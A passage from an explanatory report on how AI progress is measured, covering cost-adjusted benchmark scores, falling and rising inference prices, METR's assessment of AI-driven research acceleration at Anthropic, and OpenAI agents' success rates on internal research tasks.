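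Running experiments on METR's chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a calculation based on token prices alone would have left out most of the cost. METR suspects that its setup was inefficient and that a better one would cost much less. But the curves had mostly flattened by the crossing point, so cheaper runs would probably not have moved it far.

### Five solutions for $1,600 or $220,000

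Mathematics offers a clearer example of how a headline result depends on the effort allowed. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom tested AI models on 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised and that were still unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

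GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%, and the other four models solved none. The expected cost was roughly $10,000 per solution, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider modest for an important open problem. But this figure is an average over the whole set, so a mathematician with $10,000 can't count on getting the solution to a particular problem.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) separately reports further attempts with the same model, some with larger budgets and different setups, and stresses that these results are not a benchmark score. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 problems, at a cost of more than $220,000. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but two others in only one of three. It made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none of them.

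Depending on what we count, the same work supports very different claims:

| What is counted | Problems solved | Total cost | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official score, with a limit of $300 per problem | 2 | about $20,000 | about $10,000 |
| The same run, with everything the model actually spent | 3 | about $37,000 | about $12,000 |
| All attempts | 5 | over $220,000 | over $44,000 |
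| Only the cheapest successful attempt at each problem | 5 | about $1,600 | about $320 |

A company that published only its successes could announce the figures in the last row. Every number would be true, but the total would leave out more than 99% of the money spent. Adamczewski and Bloom created the benchmark partly because announcements of AI results in mathematics often omit the number of attempts and their cost.

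The second row is there because the researchers initially used the wrong prices. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so they used those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's actual prices were about twice as high, and attempts that had stopped at a metered $300 had really cost $545 to $572. At the actual prices, one solution cost $405, which was over the limit, so the researchers removed it. This lowered the score from three problems to two, although the model's proof had not changed. The correction is imperfect because the model had planned its work around a budget display that greatly overstated how much money it had left.

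A fixed budget in dollars also gives cheaper models more computation. For the same $300, GPT-5.6 Sol could use about twice as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra, but it solved nothing. The budget had to cover both finding a proof and writing it in Lean, and writing it in Lean can be a far larger job. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the Lean library didn't contain.

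By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems (25%) as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. That total counts solutions by anyone at any price, whereas the 3% from September is what one model solved with $300 per problem. A chart that used these figures to show an eightfold rise in two months would be comparing two different measures.

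### Same model, two harnesses

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and controls which tools it can use and what is kept in its memory. For example, a model might score 60% on a test with the standard harness that the testers use for every company's models, and 90% with a harness that its developer designed for it.

The second score may be more useful to a customer who has access to the developer's harness. But a chart that used the standard harness for earlier models and the developer's harness for the newest one would show the 30-point difference as progress. The harness doesn't always matter. Adamczewski and Bloom report that neither their more elaborate agent design nor its library of mathematics papers improved accuracy in an earlier test on other open conjectures.

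### What a cost-adjusted result should report

Readers can compare two results only if both are reported with the budget, the number of attempts, the harness and the date of the prices. The budget should cover experiments and checking as well as tokens, and the report should specify whether the limit applied to each task or to the average across tasks. An agent that can save money on easy tasks and spend it on hard ones will usually do better than one with the same limit on every task. METR adds that agents and people should both know their budget and how they will be scored, because anyone works differently with a day than with a week.

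The number of attempts should include failures, with an explanation of how successes were identified. Token counts are also worth publishing because they let others recalculate the cost when prices change, as the researchers did for GPT-6 Astra.

A score at a single budget doesn't show how much the result depends on that budget. The UK's AI Security Institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens in one set of tests because, without the limit, they succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a time horizon. A curve of scores at several budgets would show whether a model had stopped improving or had just reached the budget limit. If only one point is available, the Erdős result could be reported as "GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 problems with one attempt each, a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt, and Epoch AI's published harness, at OpenAI's launch prices."

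## Is AI getting cheaper or more expensive?

AI companies charge developers by the token, so

cost of a task = price per token × tokens used

Someone who asks whether AI is getting cheaper may mean the price of a token, the price of a fixed level of performance, or the cost of the best result available. An invented example shows how these can move in different directions:

| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Tasks solved |
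|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's best | $10 | 100,000 | $1.00 | 60% |
| This year's small model | $1 | 200,000 | $0.20 | 60% |
| This year's best | $1 | 2,000,000 | $2.00 | 90% |

Tokens became ten times cheaper, and matching last year's best model became five times cheaper. But this year's best result costs twice as much as last year's, because the new model uses 20 times as many tokens.

### The price of a token

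*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. At those rates, economy prices would fall only about 44-fold in six years and mid-tier prices about 15-fold, so the 600-fold figure probably compares an expensive early model with a cheap recent one. Flagship prices showed almost no trend, according to *A price list for 2036*, a blog post that describes the paper.

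Once a model is on sale, its price hardly changes. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed more than 21,000 list prices and found that the price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The average price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. Customers got more for their money because new models were more capable than the old ones and cost about the same.

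### The price of a fixed level of performance

Researchers measure this kind of saving by choosing a benchmark score and tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks, using models from GPT-3 to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in February 2025. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 scored 33% and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. Between these two models, the price fell by a factor of about 26 per year. Epoch AI reports a factor of 40 because its fitted line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

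Across all the benchmarks and scores, the price of reaching a given score fell by a median factor of 50 per year, with a range of 9 to 900. The 900-fold figure comes from four models released over seven months, during which the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell about 62-fold. Converting that drop to a yearly rate makes the figure much larger and assumes that the price would have kept falling at the same pace.

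Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which write so many more tokens that comparing them by price per token would be misleading. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) included them by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. It covered science questions, mathematics and software engineering from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value at their release, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. The estimate for software engineering is much less certain than the others because it comes from only 19 models.

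Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also very roughly estimates that costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, and acknowledges that the earlier 50-fold figure is not ideal evidence. Its FrontierMath example shows that a fixed level of performance can get cheaper even while tokens get more expensive. To score roughly 27%, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The cost fell only about threefold, which implies that each token was almost three times as expensive.

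The most recent of these estimates, from Emberson and Roodman at Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price of reaching a given level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. In September 2026, Epoch AI summarized the result as a price falling by a factor of 13 a year.

Zhu estimates a far slower decline. At constant capability, the price of a token fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7. Zhu compares the prices of all models on sale after adjusting for their capability, a statistical method that government agencies have long applied to computers.

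| What is measured | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Token price of the cheapest model at a fixed score, without reasoning models | 2021 to early 2025 | 50 times cheaper (range 9 to 900) |
| Cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, for the best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Cheapest way to reach a given performance | Since 2023 | 13 times cheaper |
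| Token price at constant capability, averaged over all models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times cheaper (1.4 to 2.4, depending on the method) |

### Why the estimates differ

How quickly AI gets cheaper depends heavily on the score that researchers choose. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7. A new ability is usually expensive at first because only one or two large models have it, and its price then drops quickly as smaller models gain it. An old ability may already be so cheap that there is little left to save.

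Measured prices also fall faster when a study tracks the cheapest model instead of averaging over the market. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that were not the best value, the fall was almost half as large. But this doesn't fully explain Zhu's low figure, because even when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year, depending on the level. The period probably matters too, since Zhu's main estimates start in January 2025, after many of the steep falls in Epoch AI's data.

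Zhu's result is also sensitive to the capability scale, which used ten benchmarks to link older models with newer ones. Six of them showed signs that models might have seen the questions in training. Removing those six left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but in one version of the calculation the yearly fall in price shrank from 59% to 32%. A price index depends on the gaps between models' scores, and these can differ between two scales that rank the models in the same order, as with the capability indexes.

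The price per token for a given level of capability can also fall without making any task cheaper. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, account for much of the fall that Zhu found in February 2025. They get part of their capability by writing more tokens, and customers pay for those tokens too.

Zhu therefore tried to measure the price of a completed task as well. The price rose by about 36% a year from April 2025 in one series, rose by 120% a year from September 2025 in another, and fell by 38% a year from March 2026 in a third. The series use different methods as well as different periods, and Zhu had to apply token counts from July or August 2026 to all the earlier months. The uncertainty in each series is large enough to include both a rise and a fall, so the data don't show whether tasks were getting cheaper or more expensive. The first version of the paper reported a result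 per task, but Zhu withdrew it.

### The best result costs more

While the cost of reaching a fixed score was falling, the cost of running frontier models on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Newer frontier models were often larger and generated much more text before answering.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why models use more compute: they may be doing larger tasks, which would also take a person longer, or they may be using more compute on tasks of the same size. The questions in a benchmark stay the same, so the rise in cost that Gundlach and colleagues found must come from more compute per question or higher token prices. Redwood Research thinks that most recent progress probably doesn't depend on unsustainable growth in the compute used for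 tasks of the same size.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen at a constant cost. On GPQA Diamond, progress was about half as fast once they adjusted for the cost of running the benchmark. The adjustment made much less difference in mathematics and software engineering, possibly because reinforcement learning had improved models there without making them more expensive to run.

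Together, the two trends widen the cost gap between matching an old result and achieving the best new one. Suppose a fixed level of performance gets 8 times cheaper each year while the best result gets 5 times more expensive. If this year's best result costs $1, next year's will cost $5, which is 40 times the roughly 13 cents it will then cost to match this year's.

A chip shortage could widen the gap further. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned that a shortage was likely if demand kept growing. It expected this to raise the price of frontier models while everyday users moved to smaller ones, which would quickly catch up with the current frontier.

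### The price of solving an ARC puzzle

Results on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of ARC puzzles, show how quickly a costly result can become cheap and how uncertain the starting price can be. OpenAI's o3 was first tested on these puzzles in December 2024, in a preview version with low and high compute settings.

| Date | Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, low compute | 76% | $27, later about $200 |
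| December 2024 | o3-preview, high compute | 88% | about $3,000, later perhaps $30,000 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The $27 comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, which also reports that people solved the puzzles for roughly $5 each. OpenAI had not published a price for o3, so ARC Prize later based its estimates on the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. Data Phoenix reports that this raised the estimate for the low setting to around $200. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* gives the new high-setting figure, which ARC Prize still considered approximate.

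*Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum comment, reports that Gemini 3 Pro matched o3-preview's low setting for about 49 cents. The cost therefore fell 55-fold in eleven months if o3-preview cost $27, or 400-fold if it cost $200. These estimates differ more than sevenfold because they assume different starting prices for the same model, answers and computation.

The higher starting price may be unreliable. The Decoder reports that o4-mini scored 21% for about five cents per task, while o1-pro cost about $11 per task for a similar result. OpenAI began selling access to the two models about a month apart, so technical progress can't explain most of the 220-fold difference. If o1-pro was poor value, its prices make o3-preview look too expensive and the later savings look too large. Nobody could buy o3-preview at either price, because the o3 that OpenAI later released was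 a different model.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved far more puzzles than Gemini 3 Pro for almost the same money, so the two results don't show how the cost of reaching a fixed score changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 98% shouldn't be read as exactly human level. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98%, but on the private puzzles, whereas ARC Prize tests commercial models on a separate, semi-private set.

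As models mastered the puzzles, ARC Prize introduced harder ones, so a chart of the best ARC result switches to a different test partway through. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, o3's low setting scored an estimated 4%. The best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24% for $0.20 per task, but its builders designed it for these puzzles under a strict compute limit. The most expensive attempts may not appear on a chart, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

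### What list prices leave out

A list price includes the seller's profit margin. If a company charges $10 for tokens that cost it $2 to produce, competition can cut the price fivefold without any improvement in the technology, but only once. The venture capital firm a16z argued in 2024 that open-weight models had lowered prices in this way, because many companies could host the same model. Epoch AI looked for shrinking margins and found no clear evidence of them.

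Gundlach and colleagues used the same feature of open-weight models to estimate how much of the saving came from technical progress. Companies that host the same model can't charge much more than it costs to run, so its price should follow the technology more closely. After also allowing for cheaper hardware, they found that better methods of all kinds made a fixed level of performance about three times cheaper each year.

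Subsidies can also lower the price of AI. A company that wants to win customers may charge $1 for tokens that cost it $2, and may raise the price later when investors want a profit. Falling prices alone therefore don't show whether a company has become more efficient or is selling at a loss.

Many customers also pay less than the list price. Sellers give discounts for large contracts, for work that can wait, and for cached input, which is text the model has already processed and doesn't have to process again. An agent may send the same files to a model hundreds of times. If 90% of its input is cached and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the customer pays 19% of the list price for input. Zhu could not observe these discounts, so the prices customers actually paid may have fallen faster or more slowly than list prices after January 2025, depending on whether the discounts grew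 or shrank.

Companies also withdraw models from sale. If a series tracks each model's own price, it drops a withdrawn model and omits what its users had to pay for a replacement. Epoch AI's method adds a model only if that model is cheaper than every earlier one at the same performance level, so the series can never rise, even if the cheapest model is withdrawn and the next cheapest costs twice as much.

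### Is the fall in price exponential?

The best support for the claim that the same ability gets exponentially cheaper comes from the series compiled by Epoch AI and by Gundlach and colleagues. Epoch AI found that an exponential fitted its prices much better than a straight line, although that is an easy test to pass, because a price falling in a straight line would soon be negative. When Epoch AI used only prices since January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from a factor of 50 a year to a factor of 200. Zhu's index fell in steps as new models arrived. Half of its total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, and it did not fall between January and July 2026. There is strong evidence that a given ability becomes much cheaper within a few years, but weaker evidence that its price falls by the same factor each year.

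The fall in costs could also slow. Epoch AI suspects that models below a certain size can't be good general agents, however well developers train them. Small models trained on larger models' answers also tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, so the savings on real work may be smaller.

The claim that frontier AI is getting more expensive rests mainly on Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that costs multiply by 3 to 18 each year, which covers less than two years. Such growth can't last long, because at 5 times a year a $10 task would cost more than $31,000 after five years. It also matters only to customers who need the best result immediately. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI system that can reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If prices fell tenfold each year, the same job would cost $500 two years later. A company that can wait should plan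 around the later price, but a mathematician racing to publish a proof, or a defender facing an attacker with the newest model, has to pay today's price.

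## How should research effort be counted in a claim of acceleration?

Better AI models take research as well as computing power, and AI companies have been putting more into research every year. If a technology improves at a steady exponential rate while the effort behind it also grows exponentially, each unit of effort is achieving less and less. Economists separate the two with an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective research effort

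Research productivity is the growth rate per unit of research effort. Economists often measure effort by dividing total research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so that equipment and assistants count as well as scientists.

The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb measured the research effort behind Moore's law in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). A chart of transistor counts by date shows the number on a computer chip doubling about every two years for decades, but it doesn't show how much research that took. By 2014, keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level.

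Moore's law stayed exponential between 1971 and 2014 because research effort also grew exponentially. There were 21 or 22 doublings in that period, and each took about 14% more work than the last. If the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, and each doubling had still become 14% harder, it would have managed only ten or so doublings by 2014, and the next one would have taken about eight years instead of two.

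The same identity applies to AI if we measure progress in points on a capability index. Such an index is roughly logarithmic, so points per year correspond to the growth rate.

### Two years of progress in one

The most detailed claim that AI research has sped up is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave METR internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic.

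METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at "well-specified tasks" around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is the speed-up of 1.9 times since October 2025 mentioned earlier, which METR measured on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's central figure is one of several:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
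| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |

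The result surprised METR, whose researchers had thought a clear acceleration would be hard to achieve. Because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growth in compute, they thought other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast. thezvi, who had expected a speed-up, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

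Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

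### What did Anthropic put in?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Steady growth in compute may still have produced much of the progress before and after October 2025, but it can't explain why progress sped up then unless the returns to compute had risen.

METR guesses that about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of AI in research, and calls the figure substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9x speed-up, AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7.

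The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano give a different explanation. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, although their analysis leaves open how much AI contributed. The identity shows why the size of those inputs matters. Suppose Anthropic's index rises 1.9 times as fast as before:

| Research effort, compared with before | Research productivity, compared with before |
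|---|---|
| The same | 1.9 times |
| 1.9 times | The same |
| 4 times | About half |

In the last row, Anthropic really is progressing almost twice as fast, but each unit of effort produces half as much progress. To keep up that pace, it would have to keep increasing its effort.

There was certainly money to increase research effort. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, against three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and notes that more revenue pays for more compute. METR's finding covers only the growth of training compute, so spending on experiments, staff, data and AI agents could still have risen. METR saw figures for several of these, but the public can't use them to fill in the table.

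The two explanations also overlap. If Anthropic pays for ten times as much agent work and its researchers get more done, METR can attribute the gain to AI and Imas and Garicano can attribute it to spending, and both will be right. They would disagree only about what the company would have gained by spending the same extra money on something else, such as hiring people.

### Is an AI agent a researcher or a tool?

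Headcount misses most of this new input. In October, for example, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day, which would not change a count of employees. If a researcher costs the company $4,000 a day (a made-up figure), the method that economists use for Moore's law would count those agents as 0.6 of an extra researcher. But OpenAI's agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days for every day a researcher worked, so they would count as 5.7 extra researchers if an hour of agent work were worth an hour of human work.

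None of these numbers is obviously right. The dollar figure depends on prices that include OpenAI's profit margin, and it would fall if tokens became cheaper, even if the agents did as much work. Counting hours gives supervised, repetitive work the same weight as a scientist's best ideas. The median doesn't show how much the heaviest-using tenth use, which is $23,000 a day each and adds about $2,300 to the average.

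A better way to equate agents' research effort with people's would be to compare what each achieves with the same money. METR's expenditure horizon does this, but so far only for the NanoGPT speedrun. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives enough detail to estimate the research effort behind that project. Over 82 recorded improvements, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. METR's rough estimate of 16 hours of work per 1% speed-up implies about 5,600 hours, or about three years of full-time work. METR's two interviewees spent most of their time on ideas that failed, which a count of successful improvements would leave out.

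The project also shows why agent work and human work can't simply be added together. Its maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original. People overtook even the best agents at a budget of about $3,000, so a dollar spent on agents can contribute more than a dollar of salary at first and less later on.

If we count AI agents as tools, the research productivity term in the identity rises, because the same researchers achieve more. If we count them as workers, effort rises instead, and research productivity may be falling. Both descriptions can fit the same laboratory, so anyone claiming that AI has reversed diminishing returns has to specify which one they are using.

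### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than its index shows. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The estimate was half that a few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these estimates, some of which come from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence.

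Even an accurate answer would not translate directly into faster progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict interpretation of an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Under that interpretation, Anthropic should be indifferent between having its AI systems and having every technical employee do four hours of work in every hour, at full productivity and without tiring. Finishing a familiar chore in a quarter of the time does not meet that standard, and neither does using AI for work that wasn't worth doing before.

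Researchers also have to wait for experiments, and working faster doesn't speed up the chips that run them. If staff had become 12 times as productive since October 2025 and nothing else had changed, a speed-up of 1.9 times would mean that each doubling of their productivity made progress only about 20% faster.

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output under every economic model he tried, though others at METR disagree.

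In a simple model, the gain in a researcher's output depends heavily on the assumptions. If coding makes up a share s of the value of the researcher's work, and code and other work can partly replace each other, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8ˢ. This factor is 2 if s is a third, but only 1.5 if s is a fifth. Kwa also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI systems write twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output rises by a factor of 1.6 when s is a third.

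### Was Anthropic just catching up?

Naam accepts that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but thinks much of the acceleration came from catching up with competitors. Suppose a company is 10 index points behind the frontier, which is moving at 15 points a year. To catch up within a year, it has to gain 25 points, which is 1.7 times the frontier's pace, even if nobody in the industry has sped up. Catching up is also easier than leading because the company can copy known methods.

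METR's own figures give this objection some support. The estimate of 1.4 times, which includes every developer's models, is much closer to no change than the estimate of 1.9. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the scores understate how good Anthropic's models are.

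METR's wider estimate still shows a speed-up, though, and catching up can explain a company's fast growth only until it reaches the leader. Naam's objection will no longer be convincing if Anthropic stays in front and its index keeps rising at the new pace, but it will prove largely right if the pace drops back once Anthropic has nobody left to copy.

The 1.9 also depends on the baseline. METR compares the past year with a period that began in March 2024, and that earlier period includes the speed-up that Epoch AI links to reasoning models. If Anthropic's progress was already faster at the end of that period than at its start, the period's average is too low a baseline, and part of the 1.9 reflects acceleration that happened before October 2025.

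### Are the later points worth as much?

The claim "twice as fast" also requires each point to represent the same gain in capability throughout the index. It doesn't require a true zero, because it compares differences between scores. But the size of those differences depends on the link function, as in the ECI.

Suppose the earlier models rose from 130 to 145 in one year and the later ones rose from 145 to 173.5 in the next, a gain 1.9 times as large. Another scale could rank the models the same way but count each point above 145 as about half a point. The second year's gain would then be 15 points, the same as the first year's, and there would be no acceleration. The claim "two years of progress in one" also assumes that points above and below 145 are worth the same, because it uses the earlier rate of points per year to convert the later gain into years.

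METR sees reasons the AECI could overstate or understate progress. The index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI systems may be improving unusually quickly. But METR also saw some evidence that the index had at times risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### When does a speed-up reach two?

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Naam describes as the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

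The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

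In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, without settling whether it had reached two. The main change by November was that METR could add three unreleased models to the data, whose training had finished between July and October. All estimates from 1.5 to 1.9 lie within METR's confidence interval, so the increase in the estimate might reflect a further speed-up or just a better measurement of the same one.

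Whether Anthropic has crossed its early-warning threshold also depends on what counts towards the speed-up. The total speed-up is close to a factor of two, but METR's central figures imply about 1.7 if only AI's contribution counts. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thinks that Anthropic has probably passed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

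If the confidence interval for a speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8, the true value could be above or below 2. If Anthropic waits until the whole interval is above 2, it could recognize the change long after it has happened. If it acts as soon as the top of the interval reaches 2, it will sometimes act on a false alarm. For an early warning, a false alarm is usually less harmful than a long delay.

### Can the speed-up feed itself?

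Keeping Moore's law going required ever more researchers, whom the industry had to find and pay. AI research may be different, because its product can do some of the research. In July 2026, METR published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham about a new paper that models whether this feedback could sustain an acceleration by itself.

Each step forward makes the next one harder but also provides better AI systems to work on it, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. In the table, the first step takes 12 months, each later step needs 14% more work than the one before (the figure for Moore's law), and the number of human researchers stays the same.

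| Contribution from AI | Months needed for four successive steps |
|---|---|
| None | 12, 13.7, 15.6, 17.8 |
| Doubles research effort once, after the first step | 12, 6.8, 7.8, 8.9 |
| Raises research effort by 14% with every step | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Raises research effort by 30% with every step | 12, 10.5, 9.2, 8.1 |

Only the last row shows an acceleration that sustains itself. If it continued without limit, the steps would become so short that infinitely many of them would fit into about eight years. That can't happen, so a bottleneck such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take would have to slow progress first. The 14% is only an illustration, because AI research may become harder much faster than chip research did.

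One year of faster progress at Anthropic isn't enough to tell which row applies. In the second row, the next step comes almost twice as quickly as the first and the pace then slows again, as it might if researchers adopted agents once and the agents stopped improving. METR was told that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, with signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. It found no clear sign that algorithms, compute or data would stop progress within 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks, and METR isn't confident in its conclusion.

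## Does exponential growth on tests appear in real work?

Tests such as METR's give an AI system clear instructions and a task whose result a program can check. Most paid work has neither, so a trend on tests may not carry over to it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, acknowledges that "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear".

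Some of the most detailed evidence comes from inside OpenAI, whose researchers hand part of their daily work to coding agents. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) estimates how often the agents complete these tasks without human help. The table describes the improvement between March and October in several ways.

| | Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | Tasks of 4 to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, March to October | 23% to 46% | 13% to 35% |
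| Points gained | 23 | 22 |
| Growth in successes per 100 tasks | 2.0 times | 2.7 times |
| Growth in the odds of success | 2.9 times | 3.6 times |
| Reliable 80% of the time? | No | No |

Agents improved slightly more on the shorter tasks if we measure the gain in percentage points, but more on the longer ones if we measure how many times their successes or odds multiplied. A team that hands over 100 of the shorter tasks does benefit from the doubling, because agents finish 46 of them instead of 23. But the team also has to find the 54 failures, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct. A manager who wants to delegate without checking would care most about the last row. By that standard, agents could not do two-hour tasks in March and still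 can't.

### What counts as a success

OpenAI sorts the tasks by how long it estimates they would take a person, then estimates the share that agents complete without anyone intervening. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's first report, in September, found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. If agents succeeded at 60% of tasks with help available, and half of those successes needed it, they would succeed at only 30% alone. OpenAI also updated its method for the November comparison, so figures from the two reports don't form a consistent trend.

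Success varied widely with the kind of work. These are OpenAI's estimates for August to mid-October, including two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*:

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
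| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

With differences this large, the average success rate depends on which tasks people delegate. If a team gives its agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, the average is 52%. If monitoring rises to three quarters of the tasks, the average rises to almost 66%, although the agents are no better at either job. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the improvement since March.

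On the other hand, the table understates the agents' improvement if the tasks within each time band became harder between March and October. People tend to give harder work to an assistant they have come to trust, and Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers were assigning more complex and longer-running tasks.

### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

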